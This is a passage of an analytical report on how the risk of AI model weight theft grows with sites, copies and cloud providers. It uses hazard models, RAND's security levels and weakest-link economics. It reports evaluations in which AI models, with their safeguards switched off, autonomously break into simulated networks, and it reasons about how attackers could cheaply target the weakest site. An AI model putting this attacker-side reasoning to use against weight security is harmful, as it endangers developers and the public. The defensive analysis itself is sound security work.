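# How the Risk of AI Model Weight Theft Grows with the Number of Copies, Sites and Staff

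## Model weights, the places that hold them and what counts as theft

Model weights are the numbers an AI model learns during training, when a developer feeds it enormous amounts of text, images or code and adjusts each number a little at a time. They encode nearly everything the trained model can do. Anyone with a full set and enough computing power can run the model, so companies that sell access to a leading model keep its weights secret. But to serve customers, these companies have to put copies on many machines, in many buildings and often in several countries, and a thief could try to steal the weights from any of these places. It is hard to say how much each place adds to the risk, because they often share the same software, passwords and administrators.

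### How a company spreads a model over machines and buildings

A set of weights is very large for a secret. RAND (2024), an American research organization, reported in *Securing AI Model Weights* that the weights of frontier models (the most capable models of their time) had already reached terabytes, and expected them to grow substantially. The size is the number of weights multiplied by the bytes each one takes up. For example, a model with one trillion weights at two bytes each needs two terabytes. A server with eight AI chips, each with 192 gigabytes of fast memory, has about 1.5 terabytes in total, so a company would have to split this model over two servers.

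A *node* is a server that holds all or part of the weights in order to run the model, and a *replica* is a set of nodes that together run one copy. A replica can answer only a limited number of requests at once, so a company with many customers runs many replicas. A *site* is a data center that holds weights, with its own building, local staff and host country. An *inference region* is a geographic area in which a provider serves the model from one or more sites. A hypothetical operator with 50 replicas at each of 12 sites has 600 running copies of the model. It would normally also store at least one copy at every site, from which a node reloads its share of the weights after a restart.

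Many companies also use several clouds. Anthropic sells its Claude models through its own service and through the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, each of which runs dozens of regions. The number of regions where a customer can buy a model is a poor measure of how many sites hold its weights, because one region can contain several data centers, while another may hold no weights and send its requests elsewhere. Weights are also kept in places that customers never reach. RAND names five environments that need protection: training, research, the developer's internal use, the service offered to the public, and installations that a separate organization runs for itself.

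### One full set is enough

This report counts a theft when a complete, usable set of the weights leaves the owner's control. Half of a model taken from one node of a two-node replica does not count, and neither does an encrypted file without its key. The loss is the same whether a hacker steals the file, an employee takes it on a hard drive or a business partner posts it online.

The definition of theft used here excludes imitation. In *distillation*, a competitor trains its own model on the answers of a stronger one, without access to the stronger model's weights. Alper writes in the Reuters story *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA* that OpenAI and Anthropic have reported many cases in which Chinese AI companies did this to their models, but that few cases of stolen weights are known. RAND counts distillation among the ways to take a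 model. This report treats the two separately because a distiller uses the same public interface as any customer, and having more sites that hold the weights does little to help.

After a theft, the thief's remaining costs are small. RAND names only two further requirements, which are computing power to run the model and knowledge of its architecture, the structure the weights fit into. In 2024 RAND put the cost of the computing power at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). A thief might infer the architecture from the weights. RAND cites an estimate of $78 million for training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time. At half a cent per thousand, that sum would pay for more than 15 trillion tokens.

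The owner also cannot take the copy back. Changing a password or fixing a software flaw does not affect a file already on someone else's disk. The owner can watch for misuse and ban accounts when the model runs on its own machines, but not when it runs on a thief's. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, says in CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* that the safeguards on models with published weights can be bypassed and are "effectively meaningless". A thief is in the same position as someone who downloads such a model. A stolen copy loses value as better models appear, but it keeps working as it did on the day of the theft.

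### From hazard to yearly probability

The first theft causes nearly all the damage, so the useful quantity is the probability of at least one theft in a year. This can be calculated from the *hazard*, the expected number of successful thefts a year from one source of risk. Hazards from separate sources add. Suppose, with invented figures, that break-ins at a company's only data center have a hazard of 0.02 a year and theft by staff has a hazard of 0.05. The total, H, is 0.07, or an average of one theft about every fourteen years.

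To turn H into a probability, cut the year into n short slices, each with a chance H/n of a theft. The chance that every slice passes without one is (1 − H/n) multiplied by itself n times, which approaches exp(−H) as the slices get shorter. So:

P(at least one theft in a year) = 1 − exp(−H)

With H = 0.07, the probability of at least one theft in a year is 6.8%. When hazards are small, the probability nearly equals the hazard, so adding hazards is almost the same as adding probabilities. The two differ more when risk is high. A hazard of 2 means an average of two thefts a year, but the probability of at least one is 86%, since a probability cannot exceed 100%. The same formula covers longer periods if H is multiplied by the number of years. Over ten years, the company in the example has about an even chance (50.3%) of losing its weights.

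The formula assumes that thefts occur independently and at a constant rate. In practice, attackers learn, and a company that discovers an intrusion usually tightens its defenses. The simplification is harmless when we consider only the first theft in a single year.

### What RAND's security study measures

RAND's study remains a common reference for how somebody might steal weights. It lists 38 attack vectors in nine categories, from guessed passwords and unpatched software to bribery, wiretaps and armed break-ins. It then sorts attackers into five classes by resources, and defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each of which should stop the attackers of the matching class. Several of the measures apply to the places that hold the weights:

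| Level | Attacks it should stop | Some of what it asks of the places that hold weights |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts | A cloud provider's ordinary data centers; encryption on a best-effort basis |
| SL2 | Opportunistic attempts by professionals | Guarded data centers; weights only on servers, with all copies on a limited number of monitored systems |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Devices dedicated to the weights; regular sweeps of the premises for intruders and planted devices |
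| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Chips that protect the weights while in use; hardware limits on the rate of outgoing data |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, except for production use; supervised access for everyone |

The exception in the last row matters a great deal for a model with paying customers. A company can lock an archive copy in a room with no outside connection, but a copy that answers requests from the internet has to stay reachable. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5, and that companies would need further research and development to serve a model at that level.

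One of RAND's 38 attack vectors is "additional (less secure) copies of sensitive data", and RAND warns that a thief can still take the weights from such a copy even where security is otherwise comprehensive. From SL2 upward, it advises centralizing all copies on a limited number of systems with access control and monitoring, because many other protections depend on that step. The vector concerns copies with weaker protection than the main one, such as a researcher's forgotten download or a copy on a test server, so it does not imply that every new site adds risk in proportion. A twelfth site with the same guards, chips and software as the other eleven would not fall under this vector. RAND's feasibility scores vary by attack vector and class of attacker, but not by number of copies.

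Those scores run from 1 (low feasibility) to 5 (high). RAND interviewed 32 experts, including government security officials, security staff at frontier AI companies and specialists in insider threats. It asked for their estimates, collected objections to its tentative scores and then held in-person workshops. Most experts commented on only a minority of the attack vectors, and some gave ranges or remarks instead of numbers, so RAND calls the result a conceptual "center of mass" of opinion rather than a mathematical average. RAND set aside claims that an attack was infeasible when real cases proved otherwise. The experts largely agreed about ordinary hacking but differed widely on physical intrusion, supply-chain attacks and human spies.

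Each score describes a single operation by the most capable actor in its class against an average technology company with only SL1 protection, so it is not a yearly probability of theft. RAND also counts an attack as a success if it only brings the attacker closer to the weights. Calculating a yearly hazard requires two other numbers: how many serious attempts a particular company faces in a year, and the chance that one attempt obtains a full set of weights. RAND notes that many attempts raise the likelihood that one succeeds. For illustration, 20 attempts a year with a 0.5% chance each would give a hazard of 0.1 and a yearly probability of 9.5%. Strong defenses lower the chance that an attempt succeeds, and fame attracts more attempts, so the scores could overstate or understate a particular company's yearly risk.

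### The record of thefts so far

In 2024 RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked permanently. The two were Meta's language model LLaMA in March 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in January 2024. Meta had sent LLaMA to researchers who applied for it, and a copy was soon circulating online. Mistral's chief executive attributed the other leak to an employee of a customer with early access. Both count as losses under the definition used here, although neither required a break-in, because the leaked copies were ones the owner had given to someone else.

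Outsiders came closer to taking weights by breaking in during October 2026, at Fireworks AI, a company that runs models for more than 10,000 business customers. On 6 October Fireworks discovered that somebody was using its internal credentials without permission. Greig's *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (2026) describes a second intrusion within three weeks. Criminals attacked an outside cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' research machines, and on 24 October they used that access to run their own program on the machines. Fireworks at first reported no sign of access to customers' models, but in November it said that a limited set of accounts had lost "secrets, datasets and incomplete models", according to Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026).

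The word "incomplete" is ambiguous. 林 (2026), in *警惕AI資安風險*, translates it as weights with parts missing, which a thief could not run. 杨 (2026), in *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报*, translates it as unfinished weights, which could be a complete file from the middle of training, usable but inferior. Either way, the models belonged to a few of Fireworks' customers, and no report describes the loss of a leading developer's own weights. The intruders seem to have been after something other than weights, since Fireworks connects the attack to "LLMjacking", in which criminals steal access to hosted models and resell it while the victim pays the bill. Still, the company suffered two intrusions within one month, one through its own credentials and one through a particular hosting provider.

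The small number of known weight thefts is weaker evidence of low risk than it looks. Suppose five companies have each held valuable weights for three years, or 15 company-years in total, and no outsider has stolen any. With a hazard of 0.2 a year at each company, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing no theft, because exp(−3) is roughly 0.05. So on these illustrative numbers, the record rules out only hazards above 0.2 with 95% confidence, and a hazard of 0.2 means an 18% chance of theft at each company every year. Even this bound holds only if the companies notice thefts and disclose them. RAND's interviewees in national security said that the vast majority of the most advanced state attacks they knew of had never become public. Congress did not have a count either. In the autumn of 2026 Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House select committee on China, asked five American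 AI companies for data on every known attempt to reach their weights, as Alper reports.

### From three sites to twelve

The record is therefore not enough to determine how risk changes as a company spreads its model across more sites. Suppose a company serves a model from 3 sites and plans to serve it from 12. If each site adds the same hazard of its own and nothing else matters, the total hazard quadruples. If thieves can get in only through what all the sites share, such as the login system, the signing keys and the central administrators (the *shared layer*), adding nine sites doesn't change the hazard. A site in a country whose government can order local staff to give it access could add more hazard than the other sites. The change in the yearly probability of theft depends on how much of today's hazard comes from the individual sites and how much from the shared layer.

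## The model in which every copy is a separate risk

The simplest model gives every site its own chance of losing the weights. Let p be the probability that thieves take a full set from one particular site within a year, so that the site gets through the year unharmed with probability 1 − p. If events at one site have no effect on the others, the probability that all K sites get through is (1 − p) multiplied by itself K times. The probability of at least one theft is what remains:

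P = 1 − (1 − p)^K

With two sites this comes to 2p − p². Adding the two probabilities double-counts any year in which both sites lose the weights, and subtracting p² corrects this. With K sites the first two terms are Kp − K(K − 1)p²/2, with one p² subtracted for each pair of sites. The second term is (K − 1)p/2 times the size of the first, so P stays close to Kp as long as Kp is small. The table uses an invented p of 0.2% a year.

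| Sites (K) | Straight line (Kp) | Formula (P) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| 12 | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| 50 | 10% | 9.5% |
| 500 | 100% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 200% | 86% |

A company that grows from 3 sites to 12 multiplies its yearly probability of theft by 3.96, close to the fourfold increase in sites. At 500 sites, the straight-line approximation gives a 100% chance of theft, while the formula gives 63%. The curve flattens because another site changes whether a theft occurs only in years when no other site has one. The 13th site adds 0.2 percentage points and the 501st adds 0.07. A company with 500 sites will still probably lose its weights in a given year, and the expected number of thefts keeps rising in proportion to the number of sites.

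Real sites differ in risk, and hazards make those risks easy to combine. A site with a yearly theft probability pᵢ has the hazard hᵢ = −ln(1 − pᵢ). Multiplying the sites' chances of avoiding theft for the year is equivalent to adding their hazards, so P = 1 − exp(−(h₁ + h₂ + … + h_K)). For illustration, if eleven sites each have the 0.2% probability from the table and a twelfth, in a rented building with new staff, has 3%, the total hazard is 0.052 and the yearly probability of at least one theft is 5.1%. The twelfth site accounts for 58% of the hazard.

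Shaffer and Voicu (2026), in *Modeling Local Exploit Hazard*, add hazards in the same way to estimate how often attackers will exploit software flaws on an organization's computers. They note that many low-hazard machines can contribute more in total than a few high-hazard ones, which a ranking of individual machines would not show. The number of machines alone can also mislead, since in their synthetic organization of about 3,000 machines, upgrading one encryption library on 410 internet-facing servers removes 2.6 times as much hazard as updating 560 Macs.

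### Four premises behind linear growth

The claim that four times as many sites means four times the risk depends on four premises:

1. A thief needs only one complete copy.
2. Sites fail independently of each other.
3. A new site is as secure as the existing ones.
4. Attempts at theft grow in proportion to the number of sites.

The claim about a single copy is the safest, provided that the site holds the complete model the thief wants, in a form the thief can read. A site that serves only a company's smaller, cheaper model doesn't increase the risk that its leading model will be stolen.

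Independence is plausible for a burglary or a bribed technician, but not for a stolen administrator's password that opens every site. A break-in at a data center in Oregon doesn't make one in Frankfurt more likely. If the sites could only be compromised all together, P would equal p. With the invented 0.2% for p, the probability for 12 sites is therefore between 0.2% and 2.4%, depending on how much the sites have in common.

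New sites could be more secure than old ones if they have newer chips with stronger protection, or less secure if their staff are still learning the procedures. Even sites with identical software can differ if one installs fixes later. Shaffer and Voicu fitted a curve to 1,362 flaws in a US government catalog of flaws that attackers are known to use. In their fit, most attacks come soon after a flaw becomes public, and the hazard accumulated by day t grows roughly as t to the power 0.6. A site that installs a fix after seven days therefore accumulates about three times as much hazard from that flaw as a site that installs it after one day. The exact factor is uncertain because the catalog reflects the priorities of federal agencies and some attacks begin before the agency lists the flaw.

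A company that avoids this problem by making every site identical weakens the case for treating their risks as independent, because identical sites have identical flaws. *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, describes how AISI's engineers let AI models search a test copy of their research platform for configuration mistakes. One model found a chain of five steps by which an ordinary user could reach other users' data, and the same mistake existed on the live platform. An attacker who learns such a chain at one site can reuse it at every site set up the same way.

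### Whether attempts grow with the number of sites

Keeping p constant as K grows also assumes that each new site draws its own attackers. For illustration, 0.4 serious attempts per site each year, each with a 0.5% chance of success, would give the 0.2% used above. Three sites would then face 1.2 attempts a year in total, and 12 would face 4.8. But if attackers can make only 1.2 attempts a year on the whole company, the hazard stays at 0.6% whether it has 3 sites, 12 or 500. Each site's p then falls as the company expands, from 0.2% with 3 sites to 0.05% with 12.

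Whether every copy is a separate risk depends mainly on how a theft starts. Some thefts start with a mistake by the owner. The law firm Hogan Lovells, summarizing RAND's attack vectors, lists faulty configuration that gives people unintended access. Every site adds chances for such mistakes, because somebody has to set the access rules on its storage, make its backups and wipe its old disks before they leave the building. This risk grows with the number of sites because no attacker needs to have chosen a site beforehand.

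The risk from accidents grows from a low base, however, because an exposure does not always lead to theft. Somebody has to find the open storage, recognize what it holds and copy terabytes before the owner notices. If, to use invented figures, each site makes such a mistake once in twenty years and there is a 2% chance that somebody takes the weights in time, accidents add a hazard of 0.1% per site per year. Encryption greatly lowers the chance that a mistake leads to theft. If a company copies one faulty template to all its sites, that counts as one mistake, and the company can correct it everywhere at once.

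Criminals who scan the internet for any exposed system make more attempts when there are more such systems, but a state hacking group that wants one company's weights has limited skilled staff and time. If the company opens nine more data centers, the group has the same staff but more sites to choose from, perhaps including a less protected one. The new sites may also attract attackers who would not otherwise have tried, such as the intelligence service of a new host country.

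The two kinds of risk can go into one sum. Let x be the hazard from accidents at each site and T the hazard from targeted attackers with fixed means:

H = Kx + T

With x at 0.1% and T at 1%, both invented, the yearly probability rises from 1.3% at 3 sites to 2.2% at 12, so four times as many sites gives 1.7 times the risk. A company that expects mostly accidents and opportunists should plan for risk close to the straight line. A company mainly worried about a state should expect a flatter line, as long as its sites are equally well defended.

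### What cheap automated attacks change

Holding the number of targeted attempts fixed is reasonable when each attempt is expensive. Suppose an attacker has a budget B, each attempt costs c, and each of the company's K sites offers m attempts worth making in a year, after which the attacker would only run into the same defenses again. The number of attempts is then the smaller of B/c and mK. If a group has $3 million, an operation costs $1 million and each site offers one worthwhile attempt, the group makes three attempts whether the company has 3 sites or 12. If the cost drops to $10,000, the group can afford 300 attempts and will try every site. With a 0.5% chance of success per attempt, the yearly probability of theft rises from 1.5% to 5.8% at the 12-site company and stays at 1.5% at the 3-site company. On these invented figures, linear growth in the number of sites describes the risk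 better when attacks are cheap.

AISI's tests suggest that the cost of at least one part of an attack has already fallen sharply. The institute builds *cyber ranges*, simulated company networks that a model has to take over by itself. The first range that a model completed was The Last Ones, a 32-step attack that AISI thinks would take a human expert 20 hours. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview finished it in 3 of 10 attempts in April 2026. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version soon finished it in 6 of 10 attempts, and also finished a second range, which the earlier version had failed to complete, in 3 of 10. Both networks were small and undefended, and the models started with access to them.

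In December 2026 the institute published results for a harder range, Zero Energy, which has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models succeeded in every completed run, while OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra completed 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra completed 11, because an infrastructure fault cut its twelfth short. The median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, and took 42.6 hours and cost $429 for GPT-6 Astra, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). At $168 a run, $1 million pays for almost 6,000 runs.

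Several features of the test made the models' work easier than a real theft. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. The machines ran automated protection software, but no security team watched the network or responded to alarms. AISI had also disabled a Windows feature that protects stored credentials, and a mistake in the router's settings let the models reach internal systems that they should have had to break into. The task ended with the password hash (a scrambled form of the password) of one administrator account, so the models did not have to find terabytes of weights and move them out unnoticed. The network also lacked the cloud login services that most companies rely on and that a company serving a model from several clouds would have.

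AISI, however, considers the cybersecurity test results "a floor, not a ceiling", as The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports. Better tools, larger budgets or a human guide could improve them. Peter Haigh, deputy chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), thinks it is possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks unaided. But he cautions that the test gives no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

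The 23 successes are also weaker evidence about the chance of success than they seem, because all of them were against the same network. That network had a weakness the two models could reliably find, but we can't tell from these runs what share of other networks have one. Repeated runs against one site are not independent chances, so the number of worthwhile attempts per site, m, has a limit however cheap the runs become.

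Lower costs can let an attacker try more targets. An earlier study by AISI and Irregular, a security company, found that success rates rise roughly with the logarithm of the tokens a model spends on an attempt, so each doubling of the tokens adds about the same number of percentage points. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% of the time with 50 million. An attacker who spent 50 million tokens on one target would have a 30% chance of success. Divided among 25 unrelated targets, the same tokens would give a 72% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.95²⁵). These rates come from exercises and are far higher than one would expect against an AI company, but the comparison shows why an attacker would rather have many different sites to try than one. If the 25 targets were copies of each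 other, the attempts would tend to succeed or fail together, and the advantage would shrink.

Even with poor odds, money would rarely stop a serious attacker. Irregular proposes measuring the *cost per success*, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. At GPT-6.2 Astra's price, the cost per success against a defended site would be $16,800 if one run in 100 worked and $1.7 million if one in 10,000 did, which a state could easily pay. For now, lack of access to a capable model without safeguards is a better barrier, but it may not last. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trail the best closed ones by four to seven months in attack skills, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. Help Net Security reports that Haigh expects them to reach the level of the Astra models during 2027.

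Failed attempts can also set off alarms, which could become the main limit on how many attempts the attacker gets. Suppose each attempt has a one-in-four chance of alerting the company, which then closes the hole at all its sites. The attacker gets four attempts on average, whether there are 12 sites or 500. This depends on the sites sharing their alarms. If each of the 12 sites had its own security team and the teams shared no information, the attacker would get about 48 attempts, and the total would again grow with the number of sites. In practice, detection varies. During the search of AISI's own platform, a basic commercial alerting system flagged none of the models' activity, although a more advanced one detected repeated attempts to take over credentials.

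Reports of attacks outside the laboratory suggest that attempts are increasing. The NCSC received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. The agency found that attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses in internet-facing systems, but that their attempts had become faster, more persistent and cheaper, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears*. Reported attacks are an imperfect count, since organizations may be looking harder for signs of AI, and none of these reports concerns weights. But they fit the view in NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) that AI is unlikely to change what attackers want but will very probably let them work faster and on a larger scale. For weights, the first effect is on accidental exposure.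 Cheaper scanning makes it more likely that somebody will find an open storage folder before its owner does, which raises the hazard x at every site.

### Nodes, sites or providers

The formula can be applied to any unit, which makes it easy to misuse. For 1,000 identical nodes, each with an independent 0.2% chance of theft in a year, it gives a yearly probability of 86%. But if the only way in is to steal one login that all the nodes share, and the chance of that is 0.2%, the yearly probability is 0.2% however many nodes there are. In a similar software example from Shaffer and Voicu, one web framework has fifteen flaws, each with a 2% chance of exploitation within 30 days. If the flaws are independent, the chance that at least one is exploited is 26%. Treating the framework as a single unit gives about 2%, so the independent formula may overstate the risk thirteenfold.

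The right unit is therefore whatever a thief has to break into separately, and it varies with the method:

| How the thief gets the weights | What to count |
|---|---|
| Buys a discarded disk that nobody wiped | Disks that hold a full, readable set |
| Breaks into a building or bribes its local staff | Sites |
| Breaks into a cloud company's own administration | Cloud providers |
| Steals a login that opens every node | One, however many nodes there are |

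A single node seldom belongs in the table, because it holds only part of a large model's weights and usually sits behind the same controls as the other nodes at its site. Providers deserve more attention than they usually get. One of the two Fireworks intrusions came through an outside cloud company, so a second data center rented from that company would not necessarily have been a separate risk.

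A probability estimated for one kind of unit also can't be applied to another. The hypothetical operator with 600 replicas at 12 sites might use three clouds. The yearly probability of theft is 70% if 0.2% applies to each replica, 2.4% if it applies to each site, and 0.6% if it applies to each cloud. If 0.2% is the right figure for a site with 50 replicas, the right figure for each replica is 0.004%.

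An operator can also count several kinds of unit at once, such as sites and cloud providers, as long as it assigns each way of stealing the weights to only one kind. If, for illustration, the hazard were 0.05% for each site and 0.5% for each cloud provider, 12 sites in three clouds would have a total hazard of 2.1%. A thirteenth site in one of those clouds would add 0.05 percentage points, while a first site in a fourth cloud would add 0.55.

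## Weakest-link, total-effort and best-shot models of security

Adding up hazards treats each site's chance of theft as fixed. In practice, the chance depends on how much the site's operator spends on protection, and an attacker can choose which site to attack. Economists study a similar problem with *public goods*, such as flood defenses, which protect people whether or not they helped pay for them. The protection everyone gets depends on how their separate efforts combine.

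### Three ways efforts combine

In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer imagined a low-lying island called Anarchia, where each inhabitant builds a dike along a stretch of the coast (retold in Brooks, *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods*). The sea floods the whole island once it rises above the lowest dike, so an islander who builds three meters high beside a neighbor who stops at one meter has wasted two meters of work. Under this *weakest-link rule*, the security of the whole equals that of its least protected part. Hirshleifer compared it with the usual assumption that contributions add up (*total effort*) and with a rule under which only the largest contribution counts (*best shot*).

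If three people contribute x₁, x₂ and x₃, the protection X that all of them get is:

- weakest link: X = min(x₁, x₂, x₃)
- total effort: X = x₁ + x₂ + x₃
- best shot: X = max(x₁, x₂, x₃)

Contributions of 1, 2 and 3 give a protection of 1 under the weakest-link rule, 6 under total effort and 3 under best shot. Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, illustrates the rules with a city under attack. If the defense depends on the overall strength of one wall, the builders' efforts add up. If attackers climb over at the lowest point, protection depends on the weakest link. If there are several walls and only the highest matters, protection depends on the best shot.

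Many real cases fall between these rules. Hirshleifer (1985), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, ranks the contributions from smallest to largest and takes a weighted sum, X = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃. Weights of 1, 1 and 1 give total effort, and weights of 1, 0 and 0 give the weakest link. With invented weights of 1, 0.5 and 0.25, effort by any contributor helps, but a unit of effort by the weakest helps four times as much as one by the strongest. Arce and Sandler (2001), in *Transnational public goods*, call such goods "weaker-link" and those near the best shot "better-shot". Their examples of the two include dike building and the control of computer viruses.

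### Who does the work

Varian applied the three rules to computer systems, whose reliability depends on many programmers and administrators. Each party i gains vᵢ if the system holds and pays cᵢ for each unit of effort, so its expected payoff is

P(X)·vᵢ − cᵢxᵢ

Here P(X) is the probability that the system holds, which rises with protection X at a diminishing rate. A party whose effort affects X keeps adding effort until the last unit is worth only what it costs. At that point vᵢP′(X) = cᵢ, where P′(X) is the gain in probability from one more unit.

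For example, let P(X) = 1 − exp(−X). A party acting alone then stops adding effort when the probability of failure has fallen to c/v. If company A values the system at 100 times the cost of a unit of effort and company B at 20 times, A alone would stop at a failure probability of 1% and B alone at 5%.

Under total effort, only A contributes, because once A has reduced the probability of failure to 1%, further effort isn't worthwhile for B. Best shot gives the same result. Under the weakest-link rule, both companies stop when the probability of failure reaches 5%, because any effort A makes beyond B's level doesn't reduce the risk. Lower levels of effort, even zero, can also be stable, since neither company gains by raising its effort alone. Varian considers the highest of these levels the likely outcome because both companies prefer it.

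Together, A and B could do better than any of these outcomes. The system is worth 120 to the two of them combined, so if they acted as one, they would reduce the failure probability to 1/120 (0.8%) under total effort. Under the weakest-link rule, each unit of effort would have to be made at both companies, so they would stop at 2/120 (1.7%). Varian shows that the best achievable reliability is always lower with a weakest link than with total effort.

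If a third company joins that values the system at only 10 times the cost of effort, the failure probability doubles to 10% under the weakest-link rule but stays at 1% under total effort. A newcomer that values the system at 200 times the cost would instead halve the failure probability under total effort and leave it unchanged under the weakest-link rule. As more parties join, the highest and lowest valuations are likely to become more extreme, so reliability tends to rise under total effort and fall under the weakest-link rule. But if all the parties are identical, Varian finds that their number does not affect the reliability they achieve when each acts separately.

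| Rule | Who sets the level of protection | Effect of more parties that differ | Nearest match in protecting weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest link | The party that gains least per unit of cost | Protection falls | Security of the separate sites |
| Total effort | The party that gains most per unit of cost | Protection rises | Monitoring across all sites |
| Best shot | The party that gains most per unit of cost | Protection rises | One gate that every access must pass |

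Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) tested the three rules in a laboratory in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*. The theory predicts the least free riding under the weakest-link rule and the most under best shot. The results strongly confirmed the theory for all three rules when players moved one after another. When players chose at the same time, in sealed bids, they got only part of the way to the ideal.

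In later weakest-link experiments, pairs coordinated well, but groups of 14 to 16 people quickly fell to the lowest effort. Experimenters got large groups to coordinate by starting with a few players and gradually adding newcomers who could see what the group had done before. If companies behave like the players, a developer would do better to add cloud partners one at a time and show each one the others' security records than to sign up twelve at once.

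### Where the rules fit weights and where they strain

Site security is close to a weakest-link problem because a thief needs only one complete copy. The fit is imperfect because a site's strength depends on the attack. One data center may have excellent network defenses and badly paid guards, and another the reverse, so the weakest site for a hacker may not be the weakest for a burglar, or for a government with power over local staff. The model also doesn't cover a thief who comes in through the shared layer and never has to defeat a particular site.

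Brooks objects that even the island doesn't fit the rule. An islander can build a dike around all of their own land, including the inland side, and stay dry whatever the neighbor does. On a square island with two owners, this takes five side-lengths of dike instead of four, so cooperation is cheaper, but nobody depends on the lowest dike. A company can similarly cut the connections between its sites to stop an intruder at one site from moving on to the next. This isn't enough to protect weights, because the other sites hold the same secret. The company would also have to store different models at different sites, for example by keeping its most capable model at its best-protected sites and serving smaller models from the rest.

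Monitoring comes closer to total effort. If an attacker tries the same stolen login at six sites, each site that keeps good records raises the chance that somebody notices. But an attacker who touches only one site leaves traces only there, and good records at the other eleven don't help. Monitoring therefore falls between total effort and the weakest link, like Hirshleifer's weighted sums, and the site with the worst records deserves the most attention.

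A best-shot defense is a barrier that a thief has to pass whichever site they choose. A company could keep the weights encrypted everywhere and have a central service release the key only to chips that prove they run approved software, a check known as *attestation*. A thief who copies the file from the worst site still needs the key, so that site's security no longer determines whether the theft succeeds. This works only if thieves cannot bypass the check. A chip has to decrypt the weights to use them, and somebody with physical control of a badly guarded site might try to read the decrypted weights.

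The best-shot rule can also understate protection, because the failure rates of independent barriers multiply. A gate that stops 99% of attempts and a site that stops half of the rest together stop 99.5%. However, a thief who breaks the gate itself removes its protection from every site.

### When the attacker finds the least protected site

The weakest-link rule gives a simple estimate of what happens as sites multiply. Suppose each site has a strength between 0 and 1, every value is equally likely, and the attacker always finds the weakest site. The weakest site is stronger than some level s only if all K sites are, which has the probability (1 − s)^K. Adding this up over all values of s from 0 to 1 gives the expected strength of the weakest site:

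E[min] = 1/(K + 1)

| Sites (K) | Expected strength of the weakest | Chance that the weakest is below 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 10% |
| 3 | 0.25 | 27% |
| 12 | 0.08 | 72% |
| 50 | 0.02 | 99% |

The last column is 1 − 0.9^K. This has the same form as the formula for independent copies, but it uses the probability that a site is weak instead of the probability that thieves take the weights from it. *Security investment (failures) in five economic environments* (Grossklags, Christin and Chuang, 2008) uses the same expression for the lowest protection level among N computer users.

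The effect of the weakest site's strength falling from 0.25 to 0.08 depends on what strength measures. If it is the share of attempts that a site stops, an attempt on the weakest of 3 sites succeeds 75% of the time and an attempt on the weakest of 12 succeeds 92% of the time. Four times as many sites then means only 1.2 times the risk per attempt. If strength measures the cost of a successful attack, with 1 standing for $10 million, the cheapest attack falls from $2.5 million to about $770,000, which many more groups could afford.

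Under the weakest-link rule, adding sites lowers expected security only if the sites differ in strength. If strengths range evenly from a floor a to a ceiling b, the expected minimum across K sites is a + (b − a)/(K + 1). With a range of 0.5 to 0.6, it is 0.525 at 3 sites and 0.508 at 12. Enforcing a minimum standard can therefore achieve more than closing sites. With a range of 0 to 1, cutting 12 sites to 3 raises the expected minimum from 0.08 to 0.25, but keeping all 12 and raising the floor to 0.5 increases it to 0.54.

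The formula also assumes that new sites come from the same range of security levels as the old ones, so a 13th site has only a one-in-13 chance of being the weakest. The chance is probably much higher for a new partner's first site.

It is more doubtful that the attacker can find the weakest site. Attackers can scan systems that face the internet, but they can't easily see from outside how well a site vets its technicians or wipes its old disks. An attacker who picks a site at random meets an average strength of 0.5, however many sites there are. An attacker who can examine m sites and pick the weakest meets an expected strength of 1/(m + 1). For an attacker who can examine two sites, that is 0.33 whether the company has 3 sites or 12. So on this measure, more sites help the attacker only up to the number the attacker can examine. Automated probing raises that number, and an insider may not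 need to probe. Grossklags and colleagues suggest that a disgruntled employee could easily work out how to do the most damage for the least effort.

### Several cloud partners with the same model

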